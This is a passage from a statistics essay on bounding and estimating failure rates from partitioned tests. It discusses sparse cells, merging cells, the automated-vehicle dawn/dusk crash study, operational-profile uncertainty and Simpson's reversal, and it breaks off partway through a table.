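where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success probabilities across tasks and $q$ is the average of $\rho_i(1-\rho_i)$, the chance variation between runs of one task. More runs shrink only the term with $q$. More tasks shrink both. The formula agrees with the one for $n_{\text{eff}}$ if one sets the correlation to $\tau^2/(\tau^2+q)$, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks.

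Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with simulated results for 20 tasks, run 20 times each, with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gives a standard error of 0.025, while grouping the runs by task gives 0.073, about 2.9 times as much. The 400 runs therefore give about as precise an estimate as 47 independent trials, and no number of further runs of the same 20 tasks would raise that above about 50. Real tasks may differ less in difficulty than the simulated ones, which would make the 2.9 factor smaller.

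A cell failure rate also covers tasks that were not in the test, so it needs the larger standard error. For a claim about only those 20 tasks, the runs are genuine repetitions, and the standard error is 0.020. Milletarì and Kundu add that their formula assumes the tasks were chosen at random. If a benchmark's makers picked related tasks, or ones they found interesting, more runs can't correct for that.

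### When a cell's own rate is the better estimate

An assessor who doesn't trust a cell's own rate can fall back on the average over all cells. The cell's own rate is right on average but noisy, and the average over all cells is stable but wrong for that cell. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, puts both faults on one scale. For the cell's own rate it is the variance, which is about $\lambda_i/n$ when failures are rare. For the average rate $\lambda$ it is about $(\lambda_i-\lambda)^2$. The cell's own rate has the smaller error if

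$$\frac{\lambda_i}{n} < (\lambda_i-\lambda)^2 .$$

Write $r = \lambda_i/\lambda$ for the ratio of the cell's rate to the average. Then $\lambda_i-\lambda = \lambda_i(r-1)/r$, and the condition becomes

$$n\lambda_i > \left(\frac{r}{r-1}\right)^2 .$$

The left side is the expected number of failures in the cell. The number of tests and the failure rate matter only through this number.

| Cell rate divided by average rate | Expected failures at which the cell's own rate becomes the better estimate |
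|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 9 |
| 1.2 | 36 |
| 1.1 | 121 |

A cell whose failure rate is three times the average should get its own estimate once it has two or three expected failures, but a cell whose rate is 20% above the average needs 36. With 83 tests in each of the 360 cells and an average failure rate of one in 10,000, the average cell has 0.008 expected failures, so a cell's own rate would be the better estimate only if it were about 120 times the average.

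The rule is approximate. It treats the average as known exactly, which is reasonable if the cell holds only a small part of the data. It also leaves out a factor of $1-\lambda_i$ on the right side, which would lower the threshold when failures are common. For the rainy-night cell, with a miss rate of 42% against an average of 35%, including the factor lowers the threshold from about 34 expected misses to about 20, and the cell has 157. If trials are dependent, $n$ has to be the effective sample size.

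A more serious problem is that $r$ is unknown. Using the observed rate instead favours splitting, because chance alone pushes observed rates away from the average. The expected squared gap between the observed cell rate and the average is the true squared gap plus the variance $\lambda_i/n$. Once that variance is subtracted, the condition for splitting is that the observed squared gap exceeds twice the variance, so the cell's rate must lie more than $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, standard errors from the average. The rainy-night cell lies 2.8 standard errors away if all 375 people count as independent trials. If they are equivalent to only a quarter as many independent trials, it lies 1.4 standard errors away, at the break-even point.

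Squared error may also be the wrong measure for safety. It weights underestimates and overestimates equally, although only an underestimate can lead somebody to approve a dangerous use. The pooled rate is always too low for a cell that is worse than average. If a cell's failure rate is 1.5 times the average and eight failures are expected in it, the pooled rate has a smaller expected squared error than the cell's own estimate, but it understates the risk by a third.

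The thresholds change if underestimates are penalized $c$ times as heavily as equally large overestimates. Suppose the cell's own rate is too low about half the time. Its expected penalty is then $(c+1)/2$ times its variance. The penalty for the pooled rate is $c$ times the squared gap in a cell that is worse than average, but only the squared gap in a better cell. For $c = 10$, a cell with 1.5 times the average rate needs about 5 expected failures instead of 9 before its own rate is preferable, and a cell with two thirds of the average rate needs 22 instead of 4. An assessor who worries more about understating risk should therefore require less data before raising a cell's rate above the pooled rate than before lowering it.

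No choice of penalty turns an estimate into a guarantee, though. Whether the cell's own rate or the pooled rate is the better estimate, the cell's tests may support only a weak upper bound on its failure rate.

### When two cells may be merged

Assessors can merge cells that are too sparse, and they often justify this with a significance test. Suppose a component fails in 2 of 100 tests on wet roads and in 6 of 100 on dry ones. If the two rates are equal, each of the eight failures was about equally likely to occur in either cell. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as two to six, which is 28% here. This is far above the usual limit of 5%, so the test finds no significant difference.

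This doesn't justify merging the cells. The test treats the rates as equal unless there is strong evidence against it, which sparse cells can't provide. If the true rates were 2% and 6%, the tester would need about 370 tests per cell for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An exact 90% interval for the ratio of the dry-road rate to the wet-road rate runs from 0.67 to about 20, so the data are consistent with equal rates and also with a dry-road rate many times as high as the wet-road rate.

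With very few failures, the test can't reject equality. If two large cells have the same number of tests and five failures between them, even a five-to-none split in either direction has a probability of about 6% when the failure rates are equal. At a rate of one in 10,000, we would expect only three failures in total across the 360 cells above. No comparison of two of them could reach significance, so a rule of merging cells that don't differ significantly would merge any two, including fog with sunshine. Such a rule makes the partition coarser where the data are weakest, and it keeps very large cells separate over differences too small to matter.

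Merging needs evidence that the failure rates are similar. An equivalence test can provide it, because it treats the rates as different until the data show otherwise. The assessor decides in advance how large a difference would be harmless, say a factor of two, and merges only if the 90% interval for the ratio of the rates lies entirely between one half and two. For rare failures, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about $\sqrt{1/k_1+1/k_2}$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the two failure counts. Even if the observed rates are identical, each cell needs at least 12 failures to pass. For a good chance of passing when the true rates are equal, each needs about 36, which is more than a sparse cell usually has.

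Milletarì and Kundu's results on a real benchmark show the same limits. They tested the language model Qwen-3.8-27b as an agent in five business settings, with about 100 tasks in each. It completed 47.9% of attempts in both auto insurance and banking support. The standard errors are 3.2 and 3.0 percentage points, so the 90% interval for the difference is plus or minus 7 points. This would justify merging the two settings if a difference of 10 points is considered harmless, but not if the limit is 5.

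After further training, the model's success rate rose by 8.6 points in auto insurance and by 14.5 points in banking support, each with a standard error of about one point. The gains differ by more than three standard errors, even though the two cells looked identical before the update. Evidence for merging cells therefore applies to the tested version of a component and may not hold for the next one.

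Sparse cells thus rarely contain enough evidence to show that they are alike. Merging them has to be justified by other knowledge, such as a physical reason why two kinds of road surface should look the same to the sensor. Becker and colleagues found that artificial degradations of the same family often affect a detector differently, so similar names are not a reliable reason to merge cells.

### Automated vehicles at dawn and dusk

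A well-known result about automated vehicles concerns a sparse cell. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, *Nature Communications*, 2024) matched each of 548 crashes of highly automated vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles. The matched crashes happened on the same weekday, at the same time of day and at the same place or, where there were too few, at a similar place within five miles. The study then used a regression model to estimate which features distinguish the automated-vehicle crashes from the others in their matched sets.

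The model gave an odds ratio of 5.25 for dawn and dusk, with a 95% interval from 2.55 to 10.79. The odds that a crash involved an automated vehicle rather than a human-driven one were about five times as high for crashes at dawn or dusk as for similar crashes in other light. The paper's summary describes this as crashes occurring 5.25 times more often for automated vehicles. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that low sun, shadows and quickly changing light confuse the sensors.

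The ratio is based on few crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding report in their supplement that 2.55% of the 548 automated-vehicle crashes, or 14, happened at dawn or dusk. The share among all 35,133 human-driven crashes in their data is 4.9%. Without matching, then, automated vehicles crash relatively less often at dawn and dusk, with an odds ratio of about 0.5. Matching and adjusting for ten other features raised the ratio tenfold.

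Such a change can be legitimate, because automated vehicles drive at different hours and on different streets than most people. But it makes the result depend heavily on the choice of comparison crashes. In a simple table without the other features, 14 dawn or dusk crashes among 548 would yield a ratio of 5.25 if only about 14 of the 2,740 matched human-driven crashes (0.5%) had happened in that light. In the full set, 4.9% did. This calculation is rough, but it nearly reproduces the width of the published interval, so the published ratio probably rests on something like 14 dawn or dusk crashes in each group.

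Matching by time of day also removes much of what the study meant to measure. Crashes at the same hour mostly happen in the same light, so within a set the light differs only with the season or because two people described it differently. Fotios (2024) met a similar problem in a study of whether darkness deters cyclists in five cities. The odds ratio for darkness depended on which hours were compared, slightly in two cities and more in the other three. The study therefore combined the ratios from all pairs of hours, weighted by the number of cyclists, so that no single choice of hours decided the result. Abdel-Aty and Ding did nothing comparable for the dawn and dusk figure, although they did vary the number of human-driven crashes per set and found that the coefficients settled at about five.

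The same results cast doubt on the published intervals. In a model of this kind, the standard error of the log odds ratio can't be smaller than $1/\sqrt{a}$, where $a$ is the number of automated-vehicle crashes with the given feature. For the 14 crashes at dawn or dusk, this minimum is 0.27, and the published interval implies a standard error of 0.37, which is possible. The supplement's share for fatal crashes, 0.18%, amounts to a single crash, so the minimum is 1, but the published interval implies 0.27. Either the summary table and the model describe different data, or at least one of the intervals is much too narrow.

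Even a reliable odds ratio would not be a failure rate. Cases and controls are both crashes, so the ratio compares the mix of crashes, not crashes per mile. Suppose automated vehicles had a fifth of the human crash rate in ordinary light and the same rate as humans at dawn and dusk. The odds ratio would be 5, although automated vehicles were never more dangerous than human drivers. It would also be 5 if both had the same crash rates in each kind of light, but automated vehicles drove five times as many miles at dawn and dusk for each mile in ordinary light. Matching by hour reduces the effect of this difference in mileage but can't remove it without data on the miles.

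Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge that they can't directly compare the crash rates of automated and human-driven vehicles, because the two groups differ too much in number and distance driven. The crash reports aren't comparable either. Their 2022 figures for automated vehicles work out to 25 crashes per million miles. The human figure for 2019 is about 0.5, but it covers only crashes with injuries or deaths, whereas two thirds of the 548 automated-vehicle crashes injured nobody.

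In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), an outside commentator, Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid, praised the size and quality of the data but objected that the statistical approach blurs specific problems. The study doesn't describe in detail which driving systems were involved or what went wrong in the crashes. A manufacturer would need those details to correct a weakness at dusk, and an assessor would need them to apply the result to a particular vehicle.

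Some reports of the study claimed more than it found. Hope (2024), in *Self-Driving Cars Safer Than Humans Except in Turns, Study Finds*, reported that automated vehicles struggle in low light, which is a broader cell than dawn and dusk. The share of the 548 crashes that happened after dark was lower than among human-driven ones. A review in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* restated the result as a claim about how often crashes occur. It also cited a separate study by Tu and colleagues, which found that automated vehicles on test adapted poorly to low light, so the suspicion of a weakness in poor light doesn't depend on Abdel-Aty and Ding alone.

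Later figures are larger but coarser. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) quotes a claim by the robotaxi company Waymo that its vehicles have had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. This total doesn't show how the vehicles perform at dawn or dusk. If 4.9% of serious human crashes occurred then, the share for all crashes in the Californian data, a fleet could match the human crash rate in that light and still have 91% fewer serious crashes overall by avoiding about 96% of them the rest of the time.

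Fourteen crashes would be enough to tell whether the vehicles crash far more often than human drivers at dawn and dusk, if the miles they drove at those times were also known. The exact interval for a count of 14 runs from 7.7 to 23.5, so the crash rate per mile would be known to within a factor of about 1.8. A fivefold excess over a well-measured human rate, counted by the same reporting rules, would be clear.

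## Building the overall failure rate from the cells

The upper bound on the overall failure rate can be strong even when the bounds for single cells are weak, but the most obvious way of combining the cell bounds wastes nearly all of the evidence behind them.

### Adding up separate bounds

Since the overall failure rate is a weighted sum of cell failure rates, it seems natural to bound it by the same weighted sum of the cells' upper bounds. Suppose there are $K$ cells, each with $1/K$ of the demands and $1/K$ of the $N$ tests, and no test fails. By the zero-failure rule, each cell has an upper bound of about $3K/N$. The sum is

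$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{3K}{N}=\frac{3K}{N},$$

which is $K$ times the bound of $3/N$ that the pooled tests would give. For the earlier example of 29,956 tests spread over 360 cells, the sum is 3.5%, the same as the bound for a single cell, while the pooled bound is 0.01%.

The sum assumes that every cell is at its upper bound at once. A cell at its upper bound has only a 5% chance of a clean record. The chance that two such cells both have clean records is 0.25%, and for ten cells it is about one in ten trillion. The sum is a safe bound, but the tests have almost ruled out a component with every cell at its upper bound.

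An assessor who wants 95% confidence that all 360 published cell bounds hold needs even weaker bounds. Dividing the 5% error probability among the cells raises each bound from 3.5% to about 10%. A claim about the overall failure rate doesn't need this correction.

### Tests in proportion to use

Suppose the tester shares out the tests according to the operational profile, so that cell $i$ gets $n_i = w_iN$ of them. A component with cell failure rates $\lambda_i$ then passes every test with probability $P=\prod_i(1-\lambda_i)^{w_iN}$. Taking logarithms gives

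$$\ln P = N\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\ln(1-\lambda_i)\;\le\; N\ln\Bigl(1-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\lambda_i\Bigr)=N\ln(1-\lambda).$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so the average of its values at several points is never higher than its value at the average point. Hence $P\le(1-\lambda)^N$. If the overall rate exceeds $1-0.05^{1/N}$, the chance of seeing no failures is below 5%, so the pooled zero-failure bound is valid however much the cell rates differ.

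When tests are divided in proportion to how common each cell is, differences in failure rate between cells make a component slightly less likely to pass every test. Suppose two equally common cells have failure rates of 0 and 20%, and each gets ten tests. The component passes all 20 with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%, whereas one that fails on 10% of demands in both cells passes with probability 12.2%. At low failure rates the effect nearly vanishes. If a component fails once in 10,000 demands overall, and all its failures occur in a fog cell with 1% of the demands, it passes 29,956 proportionally divided tests with probability 4.9%, compared with 5.0% if its failure rate were the same in every cell.

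For the overall rate, the cells need not be homogeneous and their number doesn't matter. But the tests must be independent, the rates must stay the same in use, and the tests within each cell must be a fair sample of the real demands there. We also learn little about any one cell from this bound. With 10,000 tests and no failures, the bound on the overall rate is 0.03%, which still allows a failure rate of 3% in fog if fog makes up 1% of the demands.

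### Tests in other proportions

Test collections rarely match the operational profile, for instance because the recordings are old or the system has moved to a new place. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) derives a bound for this case when the tests found no failures. The software it considers shuts down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong, and each cell is a kind of incident. The rule in the safety standard IEC 61508 assumes that test demands have the same distribution as real ones, so it doesn't help an assessor whose test demands are distributed differently.

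Their argument starts with all the combinations of cell rates under which a clean record would have had at least a 5% chance. Because $1-\lambda_i\le e^{-\lambda_i}$, every such combination satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} n_i\lambda_i\le\ln 20\approx 3.$$

The left side is the number of failures one would expect in the tests, so the clean record leaves room for about three expected failures, distributed among the cells in any way. Rewriting the overall rate in terms of these expected failures gives

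$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{w_i}{n_i}\,(n_i\lambda_i)\;\le\;3\,\max_i\frac{w_i}{n_i}.$$

One expected failure in cell $i$ adds $w_i/n_i$ to the overall rate, so the rate is highest when all three expected failures fall in the cell with the largest $w_i/n_i$. When the tests match the profile, every ratio is $1/N$ and the bound is again $3/N$.

Suppose that fog makes up 1% of demands and that only 10 of 10,000 clean tests took place in fog. The ratio for fog is 0.001, so the bound is 0.003. The exponential approximation is crude for ten tests, and the exact expression for a single dominant cell, $w_i(1-0.05^{1/n_i})$, gives 0.0026. With 100 fog tests out of the 10,000, the bound is 0.0003, so having only 10 makes it almost nine times higher. The table gives the exact bounds for other divisions of the same 10,000 tests.

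| Fog tests | Other tests | 95% bound on the overall rate | 95% bound on the fog rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.03% | none |
| 10 | 9,990 | 0.26% | 26% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.030% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 9,500 | 0.031% | 0.60% |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 0.040% | 0.12% |

Testing fog too little weakens the bound on the overall failure rate much more than testing it too much. With no fog tests, the overall bound stays near 1%, the share of demands that are foggy. With five times the proportional number of fog tests, the overall bound is only 4% weaker, and the bound for fog is five times stronger.

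Ehrenberger's older formula uses the average of the ratios $w_i/n_i$, weighted by the operational profile, whereas Bishop and Povyakalo use the largest ratio. With 10 fog tests, the older formula gives a bound of about 0.0003 instead of 0.0026. This is unsafe, because a component that fails on 20% of foggy demands and nowhere else has an overall failure rate of 0.002, six times that bound, yet passes all ten fog tests 11% of the time. Bishop and Povyakalo also found the formula's bound several times too low in an example of their own.

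The choice of partition also affects this bound. Suppose all 100 fog tests took place by day, although half of the foggy encounters happen at night. With a single fog cell, the bound is 0.0003. Splitting fog into day and night gives a night cell with 0.5% of the demands and no tests, and the bound rises to 0.0053. The higher bound is correct, because the single fog cell ignores the difference between test and operating conditions.

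However, a finer partition can weaken the bound on the overall failure rate. If a tester draws all $N$ tests at random from real use, the bound is $3/N$ without any partition. Dividing those tests into hundreds of cells afterwards and using the largest ratio would give a weaker bound, because a few cells will receive fewer tests than their share by chance. The overall rate needs a partition only to correct for tests that were not drawn this way. The partition has to be fine enough to capture the differences between those tests and real use, but splitting it further weakens the bound for no benefit.

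### Where to put the tests

Testing conditions in proportion to their use supports the strongest claim about the overall failure rate when no test fails, because it makes every ratio $w_i/n_i$ equal to $1/N$, the smallest value the largest ratio can take. But it leaves rare conditions nearly untested. Oversampling them does not bias the overall estimate if the assessor weights the cell rates by the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recommends the same correction, known as importance sampling, when testers deliberately favour cases on which a language model is likely to fail.

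If the tester expects some failures, there is an allocation that gives the most precise overall estimate. Let $k_i$ be the number of failures in cell $i$. The estimate is $\sum_i w_ik_i/n_i$, and for independent tests its variance is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{n_i},\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\lambda_i(1-\lambda_i)}.$$

One more test in cell $i$ reduces this variance by about $w_i^2\sigma_i^2/n_i^2$. At the best allocation, the reduction must be the same in every cell, because otherwise moving a test from one cell to another would reduce the variance further. So $n_i$ must be proportional to $w_i\sigma_i$, which statisticians call Neyman allocation. A cell gets more tests if it is common or if its outcomes are hard to predict.

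The invented pedestrian detector misses 4% of encounters by day and 34% after dark, when a tenth of all encounters happen. A set of 1,000 tests could be divided as follows.

| Division of 1,000 tests | Night tests | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, night rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 100 | 0.75 points | 4.7 points |
| Neyman allocation | 212 | 0.71 points | 3.3 points |
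| Equal numbers | 500 | 0.82 points | 2.1 points |

The overall estimate improves only slightly, by the equivalent of about 14% more tests. The main benefit is that the tester gets twice as many night tests without making the overall estimate worse. When failures are rare, $\sigma_i$ is close to $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so a cell with 100 times the failure rate of the others should get ten times as many tests relative to its weight. A fog cell with that failure rate and 1% of the demands would get about 9% of the tests.

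Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure. Testers usually estimate these rates from a small pilot, which can miss failures in a sparse cell. A cell with a true failure rate of 10% has a 12% chance of showing no failures in 20 pilot tests. Its estimated $\sigma_i$ is then zero, so the formula gives it no further tests. The tester should use a cautious guess for such a cell's failure rate instead of the observed zero.

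If every cell has to meet the same limit, neither rule is right and each cell needs the same number of tests. Equal testing can greatly raise the upper bound on the overall failure rate. With 360 equally tested cells, one of which receives 20% of the demands, the bound after no failures is 72 times as high as it would be with the same total number of tests allocated in proportion to demand.

Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a compromise in which the tester follows the expected profile but sets a minimum number of tests per cell. For 50 very rare kinds of demand and a minimum of five, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed to show a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 with 99% confidence. These few extra tests protect the overall estimate if a rare condition becomes somewhat more common. They do little for people who encounter that condition, however, because after five tests without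 a failure, its own failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

### Partition testing against random testing

In *partition testing*, the tester divides a program's possible inputs into groups and runs some tests from each. Software engineers argued for years over whether this is worth the trouble compared with *random testing*, which draws from all inputs without regard to groups. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to two books from the late 1970s. One called random testing probably the poorest method, and the other recommended it for a program's final tests.

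In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing in simulations, giving both the same number of tests and measuring the probability of finding at least one failure. Partition testing did only slightly better, so they concluded that random testing would often be more cost-effective once the work of dividing the inputs was counted. This surprised many people, because partition testing uses knowledge about the program that random testing ignores.

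Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the simulations and got much the same result. They also explained that partition testing would work perfectly only if, within each group, all inputs failed or all succeeded, which is a far stricter condition than equal difficulty. One test per group would then be enough. But they showed that a tester who knew the groups were like this would already have a proof of whether the program is correct. Real groups mix successes and failures. In their analysis, partition testing is valuable when the groups closely target failures that the tester has good reason to expect. It adds little confidence once the program passes, because a few well-chosen tests that find no failures are not a sample of everyday use.

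Hamlet and Taylor still considered partitions the only way to look for catastrophic failures so infrequent that random testing would miss them. This is close to the argument for testing rare conditions separately.

In 1991, Weyuker and Jeng compared random and partition testing using algebra instead of simulation. For $n$ random tests and an overall failure rate $\theta$, the probability of finding at least one failure is $1-(1-\theta)^n$. For partition testing it is $1-\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$, where $\theta_i$ is the failure rate in group $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of tests run there. Which probability is larger depends on where the failing inputs are.

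| Failing inputs | 100 random tests | 50 fog, 50 clear | 1 fog, 99 clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every foggy input, no clear one | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% of clear inputs, no foggy one | 63% | 39% | 63% |

The even split works very well if the suspicion about fog is right, but it does worse than random testing if the suspicion is wrong. Weyuker and Jeng proved that partition testing is never worse than random testing when all groups have the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu later extended this guarantee to groups of any size, provided each group gets tests in proportion to its size, and showed that no other allocation guarantees this wherever the failing inputs are. Their result relies on the same inequality as the bound for tests allocated in proportion to use. A test run that is at least as likely as random testing to reveal a failure also gives at least as strong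 evidence of a low failure rate when it reveals none.

These comparisons assume that the groups don't overlap and that random testing is equally likely to pick any input. Chen and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that the real distribution of use is often unknown, changes over time and varies between users. That is reasonable for finding faults, but not for estimating an overall failure rate.

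A test method could find more faults than any other and still barely lower the failure rate. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure on average once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

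The argument for finding single faults is weaker still for a machine-learning component. Wiesbrock points out that engineers can't locate and correct the line of code behind one misclassified image, so some failing inputs always remain, and it is more useful to estimate how often they occur in use. A partition still helps engineers direct the collection of new training data toward conditions with high failure rates.

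### When the operational profile is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the weights $w_i$ are known exactly, but they seldom are. In Bishop and Povyakalo's main example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes of demand. The tests match the expected profile, so the 95% bound is 0.001. The rarest class is expected to make up 0.2% of demands, so it has six tests. If its real share is 10.2%, the bound rises to 0.040.

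Extra tests remedy this. If a class's share could be too low by $\Delta$, then $N\Delta$ additional tests in that class, here 300, keep the error from weakening the bound. Adding tests only to the rarest class is not quite enough when the other shares are just as uncertain, because the worst case then moves to another class and is still about 2.3 times the original bound. With 300 extra tests in each of the five classes, which increases the total by half, the original claim still holds for any errors in the shares of up to ten percentage points.

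An assessor with a log of real use can estimate the share of cell $i$ as $m_i/M$, where $m_i$ of the $M$ logged demands fell in that cell. A Bayesian analysis usually describes the uncertainty in the shares by a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to 1. Its prior is equivalent to $s$ imaginary demands, divided among the cells according to initial guesses $t_i$, and the expected share given the log is $(m_i+st_i)/(M+s)$. Uncertainty in the shares affects the overall rate only to the extent that the cell rates differ. If 10 of 100 logged encounters happened at night, the standard deviation of the night share is about three points. For the invented detector, whose miss rates differ by 30 points, the overall rate of 7% is then uncertain by 0.9 points.

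With a short log the result depends on the initial guesses, which are hard to defend. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which Tunctürk and colleagues adopt for their systems of several language models, fixes only the prior's total weight $s$ and lets each guess $t_i$ range from 0 to 1. The expected share then lies between

$$\frac{m_i}{s+M}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m_i+s}{s+M}.$$

If 10 of 1,000 logged demands were foggy and $s=2$, the interval runs from 1.0% to 1.2%. This interval reflects only the choice of prior and leaves out sampling error, which is larger here: the ordinary exact 95% interval for 10 in 1,000 is 0.5% to 1.8%. The wider interval is the relevant one for a safety claim. With 100 fog tests among 10,000, a fog share of 1.8% gives a bound of 0.00055 rather than 0.0003, and the error probabilities of the bounds on the fog share and the fog failure rate add up. This calculation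 still treats the logged demands as independent, although fog usually affects many demands on the same day.

Tunctürk and colleagues did not apply the formula to data, because they had no log. When they let their assumed 20% share of single-statement substances vary from 5% to 35%, their interval for the failure rate of three models voting together widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. They conclude that, for this interval, uncertainty about the models limits the claim more than uncertainty about use.

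The conclusion depends on the interval. With $s=2$, the imprecise Dirichlet model would give an interval 30 points wide after about five logged demands. If the share could lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, the same cell results would produce a range of 6.8 points, mostly from uncertainty about use. The 2.6 points are also too few because, as Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge, their ranges leave out sampling uncertainty and they tested only nine substances.

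An assessor who knows only the largest share of demands that any cell could receive can still use Bishop and Povyakalo's formula by giving every cell enough tests for that share. Showing an overall failure rate of at most one in 10,000 across 360 cells, none of which receives more than 5% of demands, takes about 1,500 failure-free tests per cell, or 540,000 in all. That is 18 times as many as when the profile is known. If any cell might receive all the demands, the overall rate could be as high as the worst cell's, so the total rises to 10.8 million, the number needed to show the same rate in every cell separately.

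### One model and three task mixes

The language-model tests of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the effect of the profile. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 90.9% of the yes/no reading questions correctly but only 55.2% of the multiple-choice ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The team then varied the share of multiple-choice questions. Weighting the observed scores by question type gives the following overall success rates.

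| Share of multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

The middle row again weights the question sets by their sizes. GPT-4o's success rate falls by 28 percentage points from the first row to the last, and Sonnet's by 5. The estimates from the team's full statistical model follow the same pattern. The relative gap between the mixes grows over longer runs of tasks. If tasks arrive independently, GPT-4o has a 26% chance of completing ten in a row with the first mix and a 0.5% chance with the last.

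A buyer comparing the two models would hardly need to know the mix of questions, because GPT-4o comes out ahead only if fewer than about 3% are multiple-choice. But a buyer who needs GPT-4o to succeed 85% of the time would need to know the mix accurately. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take the result to mean that Sonnet is robust across reasoning tasks, but two sets of reading questions can't show that. Sonnet's scores might vary just as widely if a third kind of task were added.

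GPT-4o's 55.2% is doubtful. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same questions, and the paper's text ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini on them, which contradicts its own table. If GPT-4o's true score were also 82%, its overall rate would vary by only 7 points across the three mixes.

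## Simpson's paradox: when cells and total point opposite ways

Two overall failure rates are comparable only if they use the same operational profile. Otherwise, a model with the lower failure rate in every cell can still have the higher overall rate. Statisticians call this a *Simpson's reversal*, after Edward Simpson, who discussed examples in 1951. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, distinguishes the reversal, which is arithmetic, from the paradox, which is people's surprise at it.

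### A reversal worked through

Suppose two makers each test a pedestrian detector on 10,000 encounters that they choose themselves (invented figures).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 5 of 1,000 missed (0.5%) | 63 of 9,000 missed (0.7%) |
| Night | 270 of 9,000 missed (3.0%) | 35 of 1,000 missed (3.5%) |
| Total | 275 of 10,000 missed (2.75%) | 98 of 10,000 missed (0.98%) |

Model A misses a smaller share of pedestrians than Model B both by day and by night, yet its overall miss rate is almost three times as high. Both models miss a larger share at night, and A's maker ran nine tenths of its tests at night, while B's maker ran nine tenths of its tests by day. A's overall rate is therefore close to its night rate, and B's is close to its day rate.

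The remedy is to *standardise* the rates by averaging each model's cell rates with the same weights. If 80% of real encounters happen by day, A's overall failure rate is $0.8\cdot0.5\%+0.2\cdot3.0\%=1.0\%$ and B's is $0.8\cdot0.7\%+0.2\cdot3.5\%=1.26\%$. Other weights would change both figures, but A's would always be lower because A has the lower rate in both cells.

To see where the reversal comes from, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the shares of A's and B's tests that fall in cell $i$. The gap between the totals then splits into two parts:

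$$\lambda^A-\lambda^B=\sum_i b_i\,(\lambda_i^A-\lambda_i^B)+\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,\lambda_i^A .$$

The first sum compares the models on B's mix of conditions, where A is better by 0.23 percentage points. The second sum is the effect of A's harder mix, which makes A look worse by 2.00 points. The net difference is the observed gap of 1.77 points.

The penalty is zero if both models have the same mix, so a reversal requires different mixes. It is also zero if A fails equally often in every cell. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) prove in *Simpson's Paradox* that, with two cells, a reversal is possible only if each model's failure rate differs between the cells.

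A reversal also requires the two models' ranges of cell rates to overlap. A total always lies between the model's best and worst cell, so A's can be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.0% and B's anywhere from 0.7% to 3.5%. If A's night rate were below B's day rate, no choice of tests could make A look worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) adds that whenever the ranges overlap, some pair of mixes produces a reversal. The mixes can be less lopsided than those in the table. With 10% of B's tests at night, A has the higher total once more than about 19% of its own tests are at night.

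The encyclopedia also cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. This is only partly reassuring, because test mixes are not random (makers test where they operate) and an analyst can divide the same data in many ways.

### One test set for both models

If both models run on the same demands, they have the same number of tests in every cell. A model with fewer failures in each cell then also has a lower total failure rate, so the comparison cannot reverse. This holds for every partition, including partitions by features that nobody recorded. A common test set therefore protects against reversal better than standardising, which corrects only for known conditions.

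The protection depends on the measure. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, point out that accuracy is a plain average over samples, whereas precision and F1 are ratios of two sums. Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and F1 combines it with recall. With $c$ correct reports, $m$ people present and $r$ reports in all,

$$F_1=\frac{2c}{m+r}.$$

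The test set fixes $m$, but $r$ depends on the model. Yuan and colleagues studied the training of language models, where improving the average F1 of single examples does not always improve the F1 of the whole dataset. The same arithmetic applies to cells. In the next example (also invented), two detectors are tested on the same 100 daytime pedestrians and the same 100 nighttime pedestrians.

| | A: correct / all reports | A: F1 | B: correct / all reports | B: F1 |
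|---|---|---|---|---|
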